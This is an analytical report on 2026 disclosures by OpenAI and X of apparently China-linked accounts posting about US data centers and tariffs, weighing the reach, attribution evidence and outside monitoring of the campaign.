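OpenAI treats the data center and tariff clusters as separate and reports no direct link between them. The table shows what OpenAI found in each.

| | "Data Center Bandwagon" | "Tech and Tariffs" |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mainly Americans; also Chinese people living abroad | Americans; also readers of Italian, Japanese and Chinese, including in Taiwan |
| Themes | AI data centers raise household electricity costs | The US uses tariffs to dominate technology and betrays its allies for profit |
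| Formats | Short comments, comic strips, stock images with added text | Short comments, political cartoons, articles |
| Languages of the output | English and Chinese | English, Chinese (including Traditional), Italian and Japanese |
| Targets | The AI industry; Li Ying ("Teacher Li") and other Chinese critics | Trump's trade and technology policy, the US, Israel, Jews and Chinese dissidents; OpenAI, through linked X accounts |

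Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, had ChatGPT edit their work reports, posted on X and harassed dissidents. Many people doing this kind of work in China could fit that description, so these similarities give little reason to think that the two groups shared an office or a client.

Only the first cluster is evidence of how hard Chinese operators worked to turn Americans against data centers, though people who cite OpenAI's June report as proof of such a campaign sometimes count both. In OpenAI's account of the tariff cluster, AI is one of several technologies that Washington wants to control, and the operators requested nothing about power bills, construction sites or local moratoriums. The linked accounts attacked OpenAI over privacy rather than data centers.

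## X's August 2026 disclosure and the independent check of it

X announced its findings on 27 August in a post of just over 100 words. Its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations" and found a bot farm of approximately 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy. They claimed that data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, or posted AI-generated cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense.

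X attached several screenshots. According to Fox Business, one showed a comic strip titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" In another example, an account had shared an article from a local news site, the Southern Maryland Chronicle. The Chronicle's owner, David Higgins II, said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not arranged for anyone to promote the article. Anyone can link to a public web page, so there is no reason to doubt him. Maryland is in PJM's territory, so the Chronicle may be the regional paper that OpenAI left unnamed in June, but neither company has said so.

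The Next Web pointed out that X did not call any of the posts' claims false. X described the debate as legitimate and said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy.

### What X left out

X gave outsiders very little to check. It did not name the accounts or their operators, or say when the accounts had posted, how many people had seen the posts or why it suspected China. It could easily have given a figure for reach, since it counts views on posts. Its own announcement had 3.2 million views when The Next Web wrote about it.

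X was also vague about what it had done to the accounts. Axios reported that it was unclear whether X would suspend or delete them, and X did not answer Axios's request for comment. Other outlets reported a takedown anyway. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* also claimed that the farm had posted to "thousands of followers", a figure that is not in X's statement.

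The largest omission concerns the other 199,800 accounts. DiResta asked whether the 200 belonged to a dedicated campaign against data centers or were "one theme in a much larger spam operation". A dedicated campaign would mean that somebody in China decided to target American data centers and assigned accounts to the job. In a larger spam operation, data centers may have been one of hundreds of topics that the operators tried for a few days each. TechSpot guessed that the remaining accounts were attacking US tariffs and technology policy, because OpenAI's other cluster had done so. That is possible, but neither X nor OpenAI has connected the tariff accounts to the farm X disclosed.

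If the 2026 farm had the same structure as earlier Chinese networks, many of its accounts may have posted almost nothing. In *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, the Epoch Times reporter Arthur Zhang (2026) recalled that Twitter disclosed a network of about the same size in August 2019. It consisted of 936 accounts that Twitter tied to a state-backed operation against the Hong Kong protests, plus about 200,000 spam accounts that the company said it was suspending before they became "substantially active". In 2020 Twitter disclosed another Chinese operation with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 more to amplify them.

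The accounts X disclosed may also have been posting pornography. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government flooded X's search results with porn during political unrest so that its citizens could not find news. He said it had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts for this purpose. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) described a similar effect, with ads for sexual content drowning out Chinese users' political discussions, but attributed it more tentatively. Some of that spam could be commercial. If the farm X disclosed came from the pool Bier described, most of it was probably aimed at Chinese readers and had no connection with American politics.

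The total of 200,000 is also less striking compared with how many accounts X usually suspends. The company told members of Parliament that it had suspended 800 million accounts in a year, according to *X suspends 800m accounts in one year amid ‘massive’ scale of manipulation* (Milmo, 2026). That is an average of 200,000 accounts in a little over two hours.

### How 200 accounts became 200,000

Most news stories gave both of X's numbers in the text, but many headlines used only the larger one. The Washington Free Beacon wrote that a "'Bot farm' of 200,000 accounts could 'manipulate' U.S. debate", applying X's description of one-thousandth of the farm to all of it. SC Media's *X uncovers 200,000 Chinese bot accounts* described all of them as "targeting AI debate". Bolt (2026), in *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* on the conservative site Townhall, also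 applied the description to the whole farm but gave no number.

The Daily Wire's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* went further. Berrien opened with "a staggering 200,000 inauthentic accounts" and put "a targeted unit of fake profiles" at the center of the effort, but never mentioned that this unit had 200 members. He called their claims "viral", although X had given no figures on their reach. He also wrote, citing unnamed experts, that the bots were "prompting states like Maine" to ban new data centers.

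Politicians also used the 200,000 figure. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, cited it and concluded that the country's divisions were "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China", as reported in Benzinga's *Anna Paulina Luna Says China Is 'Manufacturing' US Political Divisions* (2026). Her conclusion is about American politics in general, but X had not said what nearly all of those accounts posted. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who served on the House Intelligence Committee, knew about the smaller figure and rejected it. "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," he told the Deseret News (2026).

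Stewart presented the farm's 200,000 accounts as evidence of a campaign already under way, but X, the only party that has examined the farm, counted 200 accounts targeting data centers. X did not explain how it searched and may have missed some, but for Stewart's figure to be right, it would have to have missed 999 of every 1,000. Stewart might have meant that whoever controls the 200,000 accounts could quickly use any of them to target data centers, which would be a fair worry about capacity.

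X's wording made the mistake easier to make. X gave the larger number first and introduced all the accounts as suspects in "influence operations", so a hurried reader could reasonably assume that they all posted about the same subject. X said only that the posts "could manipulate" a debate, but news coverage did not always keep that qualification. Alabama Daily News reported both numbers correctly but attributed to X's team the claim that Chinese bot farms "are fueling Americans' distrust" of data centers.

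### The Clemson search

X had not named the accounts, so Darren Linvill of Clemson worked backward from its screenshots. He searched Clemson's archive of suspended accounts for the hashtag #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from a few days in January. At least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. Linvill thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain a following. The Next Web, summarizing Business Insider's 28 August story on his findings, reported that most of the posts were links, several of them to local coverage of PJM's 2027/2028 capacity auction. Other posts carried the cartoons.

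Linvill's search supports X's central claim. Using data that X did not choose, it shows that a group of short-lived accounts posted this material and that X suspended them. Linvill disputed that any of it mattered, calling the episode a "non-story", and people have quoted him as though he had debunked X. The search provides no evidence about who ran the accounts, because a hashtag does not show where a post came from.

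He does not habitually dismiss Chinese operations. Six months earlier, in *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) had described a network of AI-assisted X accounts that posed as Australians, Americans and Filipinos and commented on each country's politics. They judged it "very likely" that the network originated in China.

The published numbers are not quite consistent. The Next Web says that each account posted two or three times before X suspended it, but 90 posts from 59 accounts is only about 1.5 each. Most likely, the accounts posted two or three times in total but did not always use the hashtag, so the search found only some of their posts. The archive may also have gaps. Or the 59 may be only the accounts with no engagement, out of a larger number that Linvill found, in which case the average would be even lower. Linvill gave Business Insider a spreadsheet that would presumably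 settle this, but The Next Web had not reviewed it.

The search for #capacityauction probably missed much of the activity. It found 59 accounts, equal to about 30% of X's 200. If all 200 posted two or three times, they would have produced 400 to 600 posts, and the 90 it found would be 15% to 23% of that. It would not find posts that used only #datacenters or no hashtag, accounts that Clemson's archive never captured, or anything the operators posted on Facebook or YouTube. Searching for #datacenters instead would bring in posts by a great many real people.

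The bigger concern is that an archive of suspended accounts overrepresents accounts that failed to find readers. An account that X removes within days has little time to find any, so it is unsurprising that Linvill's accounts had none. A fake account that avoided suspension for months would have had a better chance, but it would not be in the archive. The dates are also limited, because "all from January" describes only the posts with that hashtag, and the same team could have continued in March with different wording.

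X's choice of which posts to display is weak evidence that Linvill did not miss anything much more successful. X could see all 200 accounts and had good reason to pick impressive posts, but the ones it showed had a hashtag that led Linvill to a batch nobody had liked or answered. X may, however, have chosen the screenshots for the cartoons rather than for their popularity. Linvill's summary, "No real humans saw these posts", is stronger than his data support, because people can see a post without reacting to it.

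X published the announcement in late August, when data centers were prominent in the midterm campaigns, and did not mention that posts like those in its screenshots dated from January, seven months earlier. Readers would naturally have assumed the operation was current.

### Whether X and OpenAI found the same operation

Linvill told Business Insider that X's accounts and OpenAI's June case were "very, very clearly connected". DiResta thought that OpenAI had exposed "what looks like some of the same exact network". The images are the best evidence of a connection. TechSpot found that at least two of the pictures X displayed had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* reported the same match. Two unrelated teams would not produce identical files, even if both drew greedy executives. The accounts in both disclosures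 also used #capacityauction, a much less obvious choice than #datacenters, and linked to genuine news about the auctions.

The two companies' language also overlaps. In June, OpenAI wrote of an attempt to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI" and wider technology policies. X used the same seven words in August but ended the sentence with energy policy. X did not mention OpenAI's report but had probably read it.

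Counting the disclosures as two campaigns is therefore a mistake. Michael Lucci, who runs State Armor, a group that works in the states against Chinese influence, did so in a statement that Berrien quoted. He cited OpenAI's findings, added that X had "separately identified" accounts with similar messages, and took this as a sign of "a broader effort". If the accounts are the same ones, X's announcement adds detail about the effort OpenAI had described but is not evidence that it was broader.

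How far X's finding corroborates OpenAI's depends on how X reached it, which X has not explained. Perhaps X's staff read the June report, looked up the accounts in its screenshots and followed their connections to the rest of the farm. X would then have relied on OpenAI for the choice of accounts, but would still have examined them with login records and device data that OpenAI does not have. Or X may have identified the whole network in January, when it suspended the accounts Linvill later found, and disclosed it only in August. That would be stronger corroboration. But X automatically suspends enormous numbers of accounts for spam, so the January suspensions do not show that anyone there had identified a Chinese operation.

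There is now good evidence that the operation existed, because OpenAI has the requests, X has the accounts and Clemson has some of the posts. The overlap is much weaker evidence of who was behind it, because X said only that it suspected a Chinese link. X could easily have based that suspicion partly on OpenAI's report, in which case the two companies' views would not be separate confirmations.

The match with OpenAI's cluster also may not cover all 200 accounts. Shared images link the accounts in the screenshots to the cluster, and the hashtag links the accounts Linvill found. The remaining 140 or so could belong to the same team, or to another customer of the same farm who happened to be posting about AI.

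### What OpenAI published in August

Some confusion about a third disclosure comes from the timing of OpenAI's 25 August threat report, which was published two days before X's announcement but covered the Russian operation. OpenAI appears to have published no new report about Chinese accounts that month. August news stories that mention OpenAI and data centers together were retelling the findings of 10 June. Deseret News and Engadget gave the June date, while SC Media wrote only that X's finding "follows a similar discovery by OpenAI", which readers could take to mean a discovery from the same week.

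OpenAI's website adds to the confusion because readers can find the web versions of the June case studies without seeing the original report. The page for "Data Center Bandwagon" is dated 1 June, nine days before OpenAI announced the findings. It includes a note that the case study first appeared in the June report, and it contains no later evidence.

### Why outsiders had to work from screenshots

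Until a few years ago, Linvill would probably not have needed to read a hashtag off a picture, because platforms often gave researchers the posts of accounts they had removed, and sometimes released them to the public. DiResta's former group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, published more than 70 analyses of networks of removed accounts between 2019 and 2024. They covered operations linked to Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, among others, and some that contractors had run for the Pentagon. After a platform decided what to remove, the researchers examined whom the accounts had impersonated, how they had coordinated and whether anyone had paid attention. They also checked the platform's attribution against evidence from other sites, and sometimes that evidence did not support it.

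Outside researchers analyzed the last release she describes in detail within six days. Twitter handed over the posts from the six midterm networks on 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, and the Stanford group and DFRLab published their analysis on 1 November. Twitter's head of trust and safety promoted it, and Musk reposted him. X's 2026 announcement still lacks a comparable outside assessment.

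DiResta attributes the end of this arrangement to politics. Within months of the sale, congressional investigators and the "Twitter Files", a series of articles based on internal company documents, were presenting contacts among platforms, researchers and government agencies as a conspiracy to censor Americans. By early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the channels companies used to share information about influence networks, according to a Washington Post report she cites. Stanford closed the observatory under political pressure, and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, lost its funding.

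DiResta is not a neutral witness, since she helped run one of the research projects that her critics say government agencies used to get platforms to remove speech the agencies disliked. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, recently accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta replies that the center sent her project 15 tips relevant to its election work and did not ask for anything to be taken down in any of them. She says that 13 of the tips mentioned foreign state media and that the project thought nine were worth raising with a platform.

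The dispute over those tips has little bearing on the data releases. A tip reaches a platform before it decides what to remove, so it could in principle influence the decision, but Twitter released its data after removing the accounts, when researchers could only comment on what it had done. Publishing the removed posts is one of the better safeguards against companies silencing people under the pretext of fighting foreign influence. DiResta's explanation may be incomplete, because the political attacks began at about the same time as the change of owner, and Musk might have ended the releases even without them.

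X also became slower to act on what other companies had found. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* examined 90 X accounts, 85 of them Chinese, that Meta had publicly identified as part of influence networks. DiResta says 81 accounts linked to China were still active when her colleagues checked. She found it remarkable that 11 weeks passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement in 2026, because in the earlier period the two companies would have been talking.

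Rogers welcomed X's post as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta agreed that exposure was good but pointed out that X had revealed little beyond the accounts' existence, and that Twitter used to publish the data with such disclosures. Five days after Rogers released her documents about the Global Engagement Center, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda and map bot networks for her office.

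## Who ran the accounts: the evidence for a Chinese link

X said only that it suspected its 200,000 accounts were Chinese, so almost everything public about who ran the two campaigns comes from OpenAI. Attribution can move from the country to the organization, its client and any direction by the national government, but each step needs its own evidence. For the data center accounts, OpenAI identified a type of employer and a type of client, and called both "likely". For the tariff accounts, it identified little more than the country.

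### The country

The evidence linking both clusters to China is strong, although no single part of it would be enough. Both groups wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Simplified characters are also standard in Singapore, which keeps the same time as Beijing, but they still help rule out other places. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes an unrelated case in which users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consulting firm but wrote in Simplified characters rather than the Traditional ones typical there, so OpenAI suspected that they were really on the mainland. VPN use is weaker evidence, since people everywhere have ordinary reasons for it.

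The users' requests to ChatGPT are stronger evidence. The data center team had ChatGPT polish work reports and tried to harass Chinese dissidents whom few Americans have heard of. OpenAI's Albert Zhang said the team was active during Beijing business hours. One of the tariff users told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit the PRC. An impostor trying to frame China would have had to give ChatGPT a lot of routine office work on the chance that OpenAI would read it. The public posts hid any connection with China, so the operators probably did not expect anyone to see their requests.

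The evidence is weaker for the accounts that falsely claimed a ChatGPT data leak. OpenAI has no ChatGPT requests from them and calls them Chinese because of their link on X to the tariff accounts.

### The data center team's employer and clients

OpenAI judged that the people running the accounts that targeted data centers were likely on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. Axios shortened this to users linked to "a Chinese government contractor", which is accurate but could lead readers to think the company worked for the central government. China has more than 30 provincial-level governments, including those of large cities such as Shanghai and Chongqing.

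OpenAI does not name the company or the province, or explain how it identified the employer. The operators uploaded a report on their objectives and methods, which might well mention a client. OpenAI could also have used registration details or something else in the chats. If OpenAI named the company, outsiders could look up its contracts, staff and other customers.

OpenAI may be right about the employer, but it does not say that any of the employer's clients ordered the data center posts. Staff at a company with government clients could have insulted Teacher Li for one customer and drawn cartoons about electricity bills for another, or on the company's own initiative. OpenAI makes the modest claim that the activity "appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem" that supports the party-state's priorities. As support, it links to research by ChinaFile, an online magazine about China.

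### The market for "public opinion guidance"

ChinaFile's *Message Control* draws on about 3,100 procurement notices that Chinese central and local authorities issued between January 2007 and August 2020. The buyers wanted help tracking what people said online and "guiding" it, which often means diluting unwelcome posts with friendly or irrelevant ones. Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers among the awarded contracts, followed by the police, but courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices also bought these services. Most of them wanted to know what the public was saying about them. In 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies at every level to monitor public opinion and respond to it. Officials who let a complaint escalate can damage their careers.

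Some agencies wanted vendors to supply people as well as software. A hospital in Chengdu, for example, sought a team of at least 50 "Internet commenters." In 2019 Beijing's High People's Court asked for 30,000 accounts on Weibo and other Chinese websites. Its own commenters would use them while appearing to write from 40 cities. The police in Tieling, a minor city in the northeast, wanted to post comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from thousands of accounts, with the posting partly automated.

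Cases like Tieling's have since become more common. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes many competing vendors, a large share of them connected to state media. A growing number of local authorities, including those of cities with little international exposure, want their vendors to cover Western platforms and control thousands of inauthentic accounts. A private company that posts on X and has provincial governments among its clients is therefore an ordinary business in China, and its existence doesn't imply an order from Beijing.

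The topic of the posts is odder. Ohlberg gives two reasons for Chinese interest in Western platforms. Local officials worry that a scandal about them could start abroad, among Chinese people who use those platforms. Beijing also sees the platforms as a place to compete with the West, and military and state security units run some of the more targeted campaigns there. Harassing Teacher Li fits the first reason. Cartoons about American electricity bills fit the second, but it is hard to see what a provincial government would gain from them.

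One possible explanation is commercial. Ohlberg writes that some of these companies hope to move up from hospitals and local offices to national and military customers. A campaign aimed at Americans might make a good sample of their work. In June 2025, KPBS (2025) carried a report that one Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write marketing materials for its services. OpenAI does not report that the data center team did this, so the commercial explanation is only a guess.

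Procurement records are an imperfect guide to the market. A notice shows what an agency wanted to buy, which may be more than it received. Only a handful of the notices ChinaFile found describe online commenting in detail, and ChinaFile's *Methodology* acknowledges that its researchers could not do first-hand reporting in China. Military and intelligence units typically do not publish detailed procurement information, so the notices will make the market look more local than it is.

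### The tariff team and its police vocabulary

OpenAI found hints of a police connection in the tariff users' other requests. The users asked for assessments of the risks that public opinion posed in cases of protest, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, incidents involving the police, traffic enforcement and petitioning, in which Chinese citizens take grievances to higher authorities. OpenAI thought the language of these requests was consistent with the users being associated with China's public security system, which runs the police.

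However, contractors also write such assessments for the police. According to ChinaFile, the Beijing Traffic Police wanted a contractor to provide analysts around the clock and expected to need 10 to 15 bulletins on sensitive public opinion every day. A contractor's employee writing those bulletins would use much the same words as an officer. The vocabulary is therefore better evidence of who the assessments were for than of who employed the writers.

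One user also described the social media accounts they operated as a "water army" (*shuijun*), common Chinese slang for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. This is close to an admission that the accounts were fake, so it is good evidence that the operation existed, but the term is too widely used to reveal much about who employed the user.

OpenAI concluded that the users were likely "supporting activities aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but could not establish their precise institution. That description would easily fit a patriotic volunteer. Ohlberg mentions a network of 20 million part-time volunteers, organized through the Communist Youth League, who comment on Chinese social media. But the tariff users had ChatGPT edit work reports, which suggests that the activity was their job.

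### Comparison with the "cyber special operations" case

OpenAI established more about the law-enforcement user it described in February. This user's status reports described a police effort to silence critics and discredit foreign opponents, which the user called "cyber special operations." OpenAI checked parts of the reports against public evidence. One report listed hashtags from a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, including an awkward Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont." OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that phrase on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October 2025.

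The user also described a website that published dissidents' personal information. OpenAI had linked that site to Spamouflage in 2024, and Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023. Also in 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of running fake accounts to harass dissidents. The user's police ties, the rare hashtag and the website all suggested a Chinese link, and the two companies had reached similar conclusions separately. However, OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all of the user's claims.

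OpenAI has published no comparable chain of evidence for the June clusters. It matched the operators' requests to posts on X, which shows what they did, but it has not matched their work reports to a known government operation.

The campaigns share some themes. In mid-October 2025 the law-enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan the attack on Takaichi. The plan used complaints about the cost of living, and anger at US tariffs to distract from Japan's relations with China. According to a later status report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. The data center team also used living costs and tried to recruit an influencer, while the tariff team attacked US trade policy. The teams may have shared a playbook, but the cost of living and tariffs were two of the most common political complaints of the period, so unrelated teams could easily have chosen them. A provincial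 police force might have been a client of the company behind the data center campaign, but OpenAI does not say what kinds of agencies the company's clients were.

### The images of President Marcos

The tariff accounts have one visible connection to an earlier case. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a small network of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts about the South China Sea, where China, Vietnam and the Philippines have overlapping territorial claims. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes posts about environmental damage by Vietnam, Cantonese insults aimed at Hong Kong democracy activists, and claims that Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos had used drugs. The title combines the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims on maps with the long dashes in the AI-written posts.

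An X account that posted one of the tariff team's Trump cartoons also posted images of Marcos that accounts from the 2025 operation had shared. In OpenAI's side-by-side example, the newer account posted a cartoon that included a picture of Marcos supposedly taking drugs, and the older one shared a video of the same scene.

This overlap does not show that one team ran both operations. OpenAI's models had not made the video, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or a digitally altered recording, so it was public and anyone could have copied it. Marcos also has many domestic opponents who might want to share it. OpenAI called the overlap insufficient to establish a connection, though it thought the images reinforced the impression of a "nexus of activity".

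The account posted images against both American tariffs and the president of the Philippines, a mix of interests that is more natural for a propagandist working on China's behalf than for an American. That modestly strengthens the already strong case for a Chinese origin, but it doesn't show who employed the person behind the account. The 2025 case would not have settled that question either. OpenAI described those ChatGPT accounts only as "potentially affiliated" with a covert operation from China, and it noticed a resemblance to Spamouflage but found no technical links.

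### Why anyone in China would post about data centers

OpenAI's argument about motive relies on a comparison with earlier attacks on rare-earth companies. In 2022 Spamouflage accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company, over a rare-earth processing plant it planned to build in Texas. They later targeted the Canadian company Appia and the American company USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant concluded that the accounts aimed to harm competitors of China's dominant rare-earth industry.

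OpenAI also points to the timing. China's 2021 Five-Year Plan named high-end rare-earth materials as a priority, and the attacks on the mining companies followed. In October 2025 the party adopted recommendations for the next plan that gave AI a similar status, and accounts attacking OpenAI appeared late that year. OpenAI says that in both cases inauthentic accounts targeted private companies in sectors that Beijing considered important to its development and security.

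OpenAI compares the rare-earth campaigns to the accounts that spread false claims of a ChatGPT data leak. Those accounts also attacked a particular company, but they have the least direct connection to China. The data center posts are a poorer match because, as OpenAI describes them, they blamed the AI industry in general and did not single out a company or oppose a particular site. Anyone trying to stop construction would do better to target a project awaiting county approval, much as the 2022 accounts targeted the Lynas plant. The industries also differ, since China was protecting a lead in rare earths, whereas OpenAI says the US is ahead in AI.

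The timing is weak evidence. A Five-Year Plan covers so many industries that an attack on almost any advanced foreign company would follow some stated priority. A simpler explanation for the data center posts is that the operators may have written about a capacity auction in January because it was in the news.

Still, the motive OpenAI suggests is plausible, because China and the US are competing over AI and slower construction in America would help Chinese companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) described the posts as a "potential bid" to hinder American competitiveness, and the evidence supports little more than that. OpenAI also benefits if people see opposition to data centers as a threat to the country. According to The Next Web, Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had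 seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in the construction.

Another possibility is that the operators were filling a quota. According to the 2025 report that KPBS carried, Chinese propagandists had used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their posting for their bosses. ChinaFile found that the Beijing court wanted software to score its commenters. Only original comments would earn points, and those that took longer to write would earn fewer. ChinaFile's description of the scoring mentions no reward for changing a reader's mind. ChatGPT would be very useful to a worker under rules like these because it can turn a morning's news into dozens of original comments. Nobody has shown that the data center team worked under such rules, but they would explain why a team might keep producing posts that no one answered.

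Data centers may also have been just one of many themes. DiResta raised that possibility about X's bot farm, and it would fit the few days of posts that Linvill found. The team's plan for Facebook called for new accounts to post about current affairs to seem real, so some of the electricity posts could have been filler for accounts with another purpose. However, OpenAI says that the cluster "primarily" targeted Americans and describes data centers as the subject of that work. Linvill's search also relied on a single hashtag, so it could have missed posts. A count of the operators' requests by topic and month would largely settle the question.

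These explanations can all be partly true. A provincial office might hire a contractor to show that it supports the party's AI priorities, and the contractor might pick a suitable story from an American newspaper for employees who have a daily quota of comments to post. National policy would then have influenced the choice of subject without anyone in Beijing ordering the posts. This seems the most natural reading of what OpenAI has published, but a single contract or set of instructions could disprove it.

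### China's response and the choice of ChatGPT

China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with OpenAI's research. *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), a Reuters story published by the South China Morning Post, also quotes the embassy as saying that China opposed "groundless attacks or smears" and was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". The quoted statement does not address the contractor, the provincial clients or any of the posts. It has little value as evidence, because a government would probably say the same whether or not it was responsible. If a contractor did the work for a provincial office, the embassy may have known nothing about it.

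OpenAI found it "ironic" that the operators used an American model to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why they did. Alternatives were available, since according to the law-enforcement user's reports, police teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Convenience is one likely reason, because ChatGPT could quickly produce both colloquial English and cartoons. Ohlberg writes that companies in this business are short of staff with good foreign-language skills and that generative AI eases the shortage. A private company may also have been free to ignore any police rules about which models to use.

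Letting an American company store work reports in ChatGPT was careless, but this is weak evidence that a contractor rather than a government office ran the accounts. The law-enforcement user did the same, while describing an operation that supposedly relied on locally run models.

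## What outside monitoring of the online data-center debate found

OpenAI and X each looked for inauthentic accounts and found some, but neither measured how much of the argument over data centers came from them. Several companies that monitor social media for clients looked more widely and found that the argument was mostly American. They also found a lot of AI-generated spam, probably posted to earn advertising money.

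### Graphika's June statement

Graphika, a New York company that maps online networks, had been following opposition to data centers on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms for about a year when OpenAI published its June report. Its analyst Dina Sadek said in a statement to WIRED for *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that Graphika had "not yet seen evidence of organized or scaled influence operations" that it could trace to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts on several platforms that used AI-generated avatars to comment on many social issues and "sporadically" mentioned American technology companies. The other was a number of Facebook pages that posted AI-made images against data centers and often had administrators in Bangladesh. Sadek thought these pages might exist only to make money.

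In News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026), a copy of a Straits Times article, Sadek said there was no doubt that Americans were leading the online conversation about data centers. But she expected foreign operators to try to influence American debates, including this one, before the midterms.

Graphika's statement is probably the best outside evidence about the conversation as a whole, because the company had followed the subject for a year instead of starting from a few suspicious accounts. But neither of its exceptions seems to match the accounts OpenAI had just exposed, some of which had posted on X in January. Graphika either missed them or thought them too minor to mention. Such monitoring relies on patterns in public posts, such as many accounts sharing the same picture, and accounts that X suspends within days leave few posts to find. It also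 can't cover private Facebook groups, where residents fighting a local project may do much of their talking. And someone who patiently ran one believable account by hand would look like any other resident. The statement is therefore good evidence against a large foreign campaign on public platforms, but it can't rule out a small or careful one.

### The 119 Spamouflage accounts

A later news summary seems to contradict Sadek. Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find*, published on 28 August, credits Graphika with identifying 119 inauthentic accounts on 10 platforms and linking them to Spamouflage. The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centers and technology competition between the US and China. The summary gives no date, title or link for Graphika's analysis, so the figure warrants some caution. It is also unclear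 whether the analysis came before or after Sadek's statement.

If it came after her statement, part of the statement is out of date, because Graphika has since traced an organized network posting about data centers to a foreign actor. The 119 accounts might also be the network in her first exception, which was also spread across platforms and posted about many subjects. If so, Graphika had simply worked out who was behind it.

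Either way, the finding barely weakens her main point. Spamouflage has used thousands of accounts on more than 50 platforms and websites since at least 2017, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024). By comparison, 119 accounts is a small effort, about a dozen per platform, and Radio Big Boy doesn't report how many of their posts were about data centers. Americans could easily still have been leading the conversation.

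On 30 October, four days before the midterms, Graphika published more on Spamouflage in *The #Americans* (2026). The report describes three sets of activity on X in which linked accounts posed as US voters or amplified divisive political posts. The accounts questioned the integrity of elections, attacked Democratic leaders over the October 2025 government shutdown and criticized immigration policy. None of the key findings mentions data centers. Graphika had been following the data-center debate for well over a year, so it would probably have said so if the network had made data centers a major theme of its election work.

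The October findings also show how outsiders link accounts without a platform's login records. Some of the accounts had earlier attacked Chinese dissidents and the Falun Gong spiritual movement, as Spamouflage accounts typically do. In all three sets, Graphika found English posts or replies with full-width punctuation, the wide commas and periods that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. This clue is useful when operators type their own English, but it would be less help with a team like the one OpenAI caught, because text pasted from ChatGPT would usually have ordinary punctuation.

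Darren Linvill of Clemson, who had checked X's claim in August, told the Associated Press that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). In June he had told the Straits Times that he did not think China was particularly preoccupied with data centers. He said most Chinese operations aim at Chinese people living in the West or at neighbors such as Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines.

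### Facebook pages that make money from the anger

The Facebook pages in Graphika's second exception were far more successful than any China-linked account known to have posted about data centers. 404 Media found hundreds of them, with names such as "Life in Texas," "History of Wisconsin" and "Life Is Idaho." One common image showed farmland with a mowed message saying that not an inch was worth giving up to a data center. The Michigan version added a lake and a water tower labeled "Michigan." The Kentucky version mentioned bourbon and horses, and its caption said a local farmer had mowed the letters in protest. One reader commented that the same story appeared on Facebook about farmers in every state.

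The pages also recycle real news. Delsia Bare and her mother turned down $26 million for Kentucky farmland wanted for a data center. A page for fans of Alabama's football team moved the story to Alabama, put an Alabama flag in the picture and praised the women's "Alabama pride." Another post kept the story in Kentucky but replaced the two women with an AI-generated couple holding two children.

404 Media could not establish who ran the pages. Many listed the same contact email address, but nobody replied to messages sent there. The pages worked like earlier Facebook content farms, some of them run from abroad, which earn money from advertisements and links. Data centers suit this business well. McKenzie Sadeghi of the monitoring company Alethea (2026) pointed out that the subject is relevant in all 50 states and constantly in the news. A spammer can therefore reuse one picture for every state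 by changing the state's name.

Many of the images had thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. The Alabama post had only 56 likes and five shares, while the 59 accounts Linvill identified had no likes or shares.

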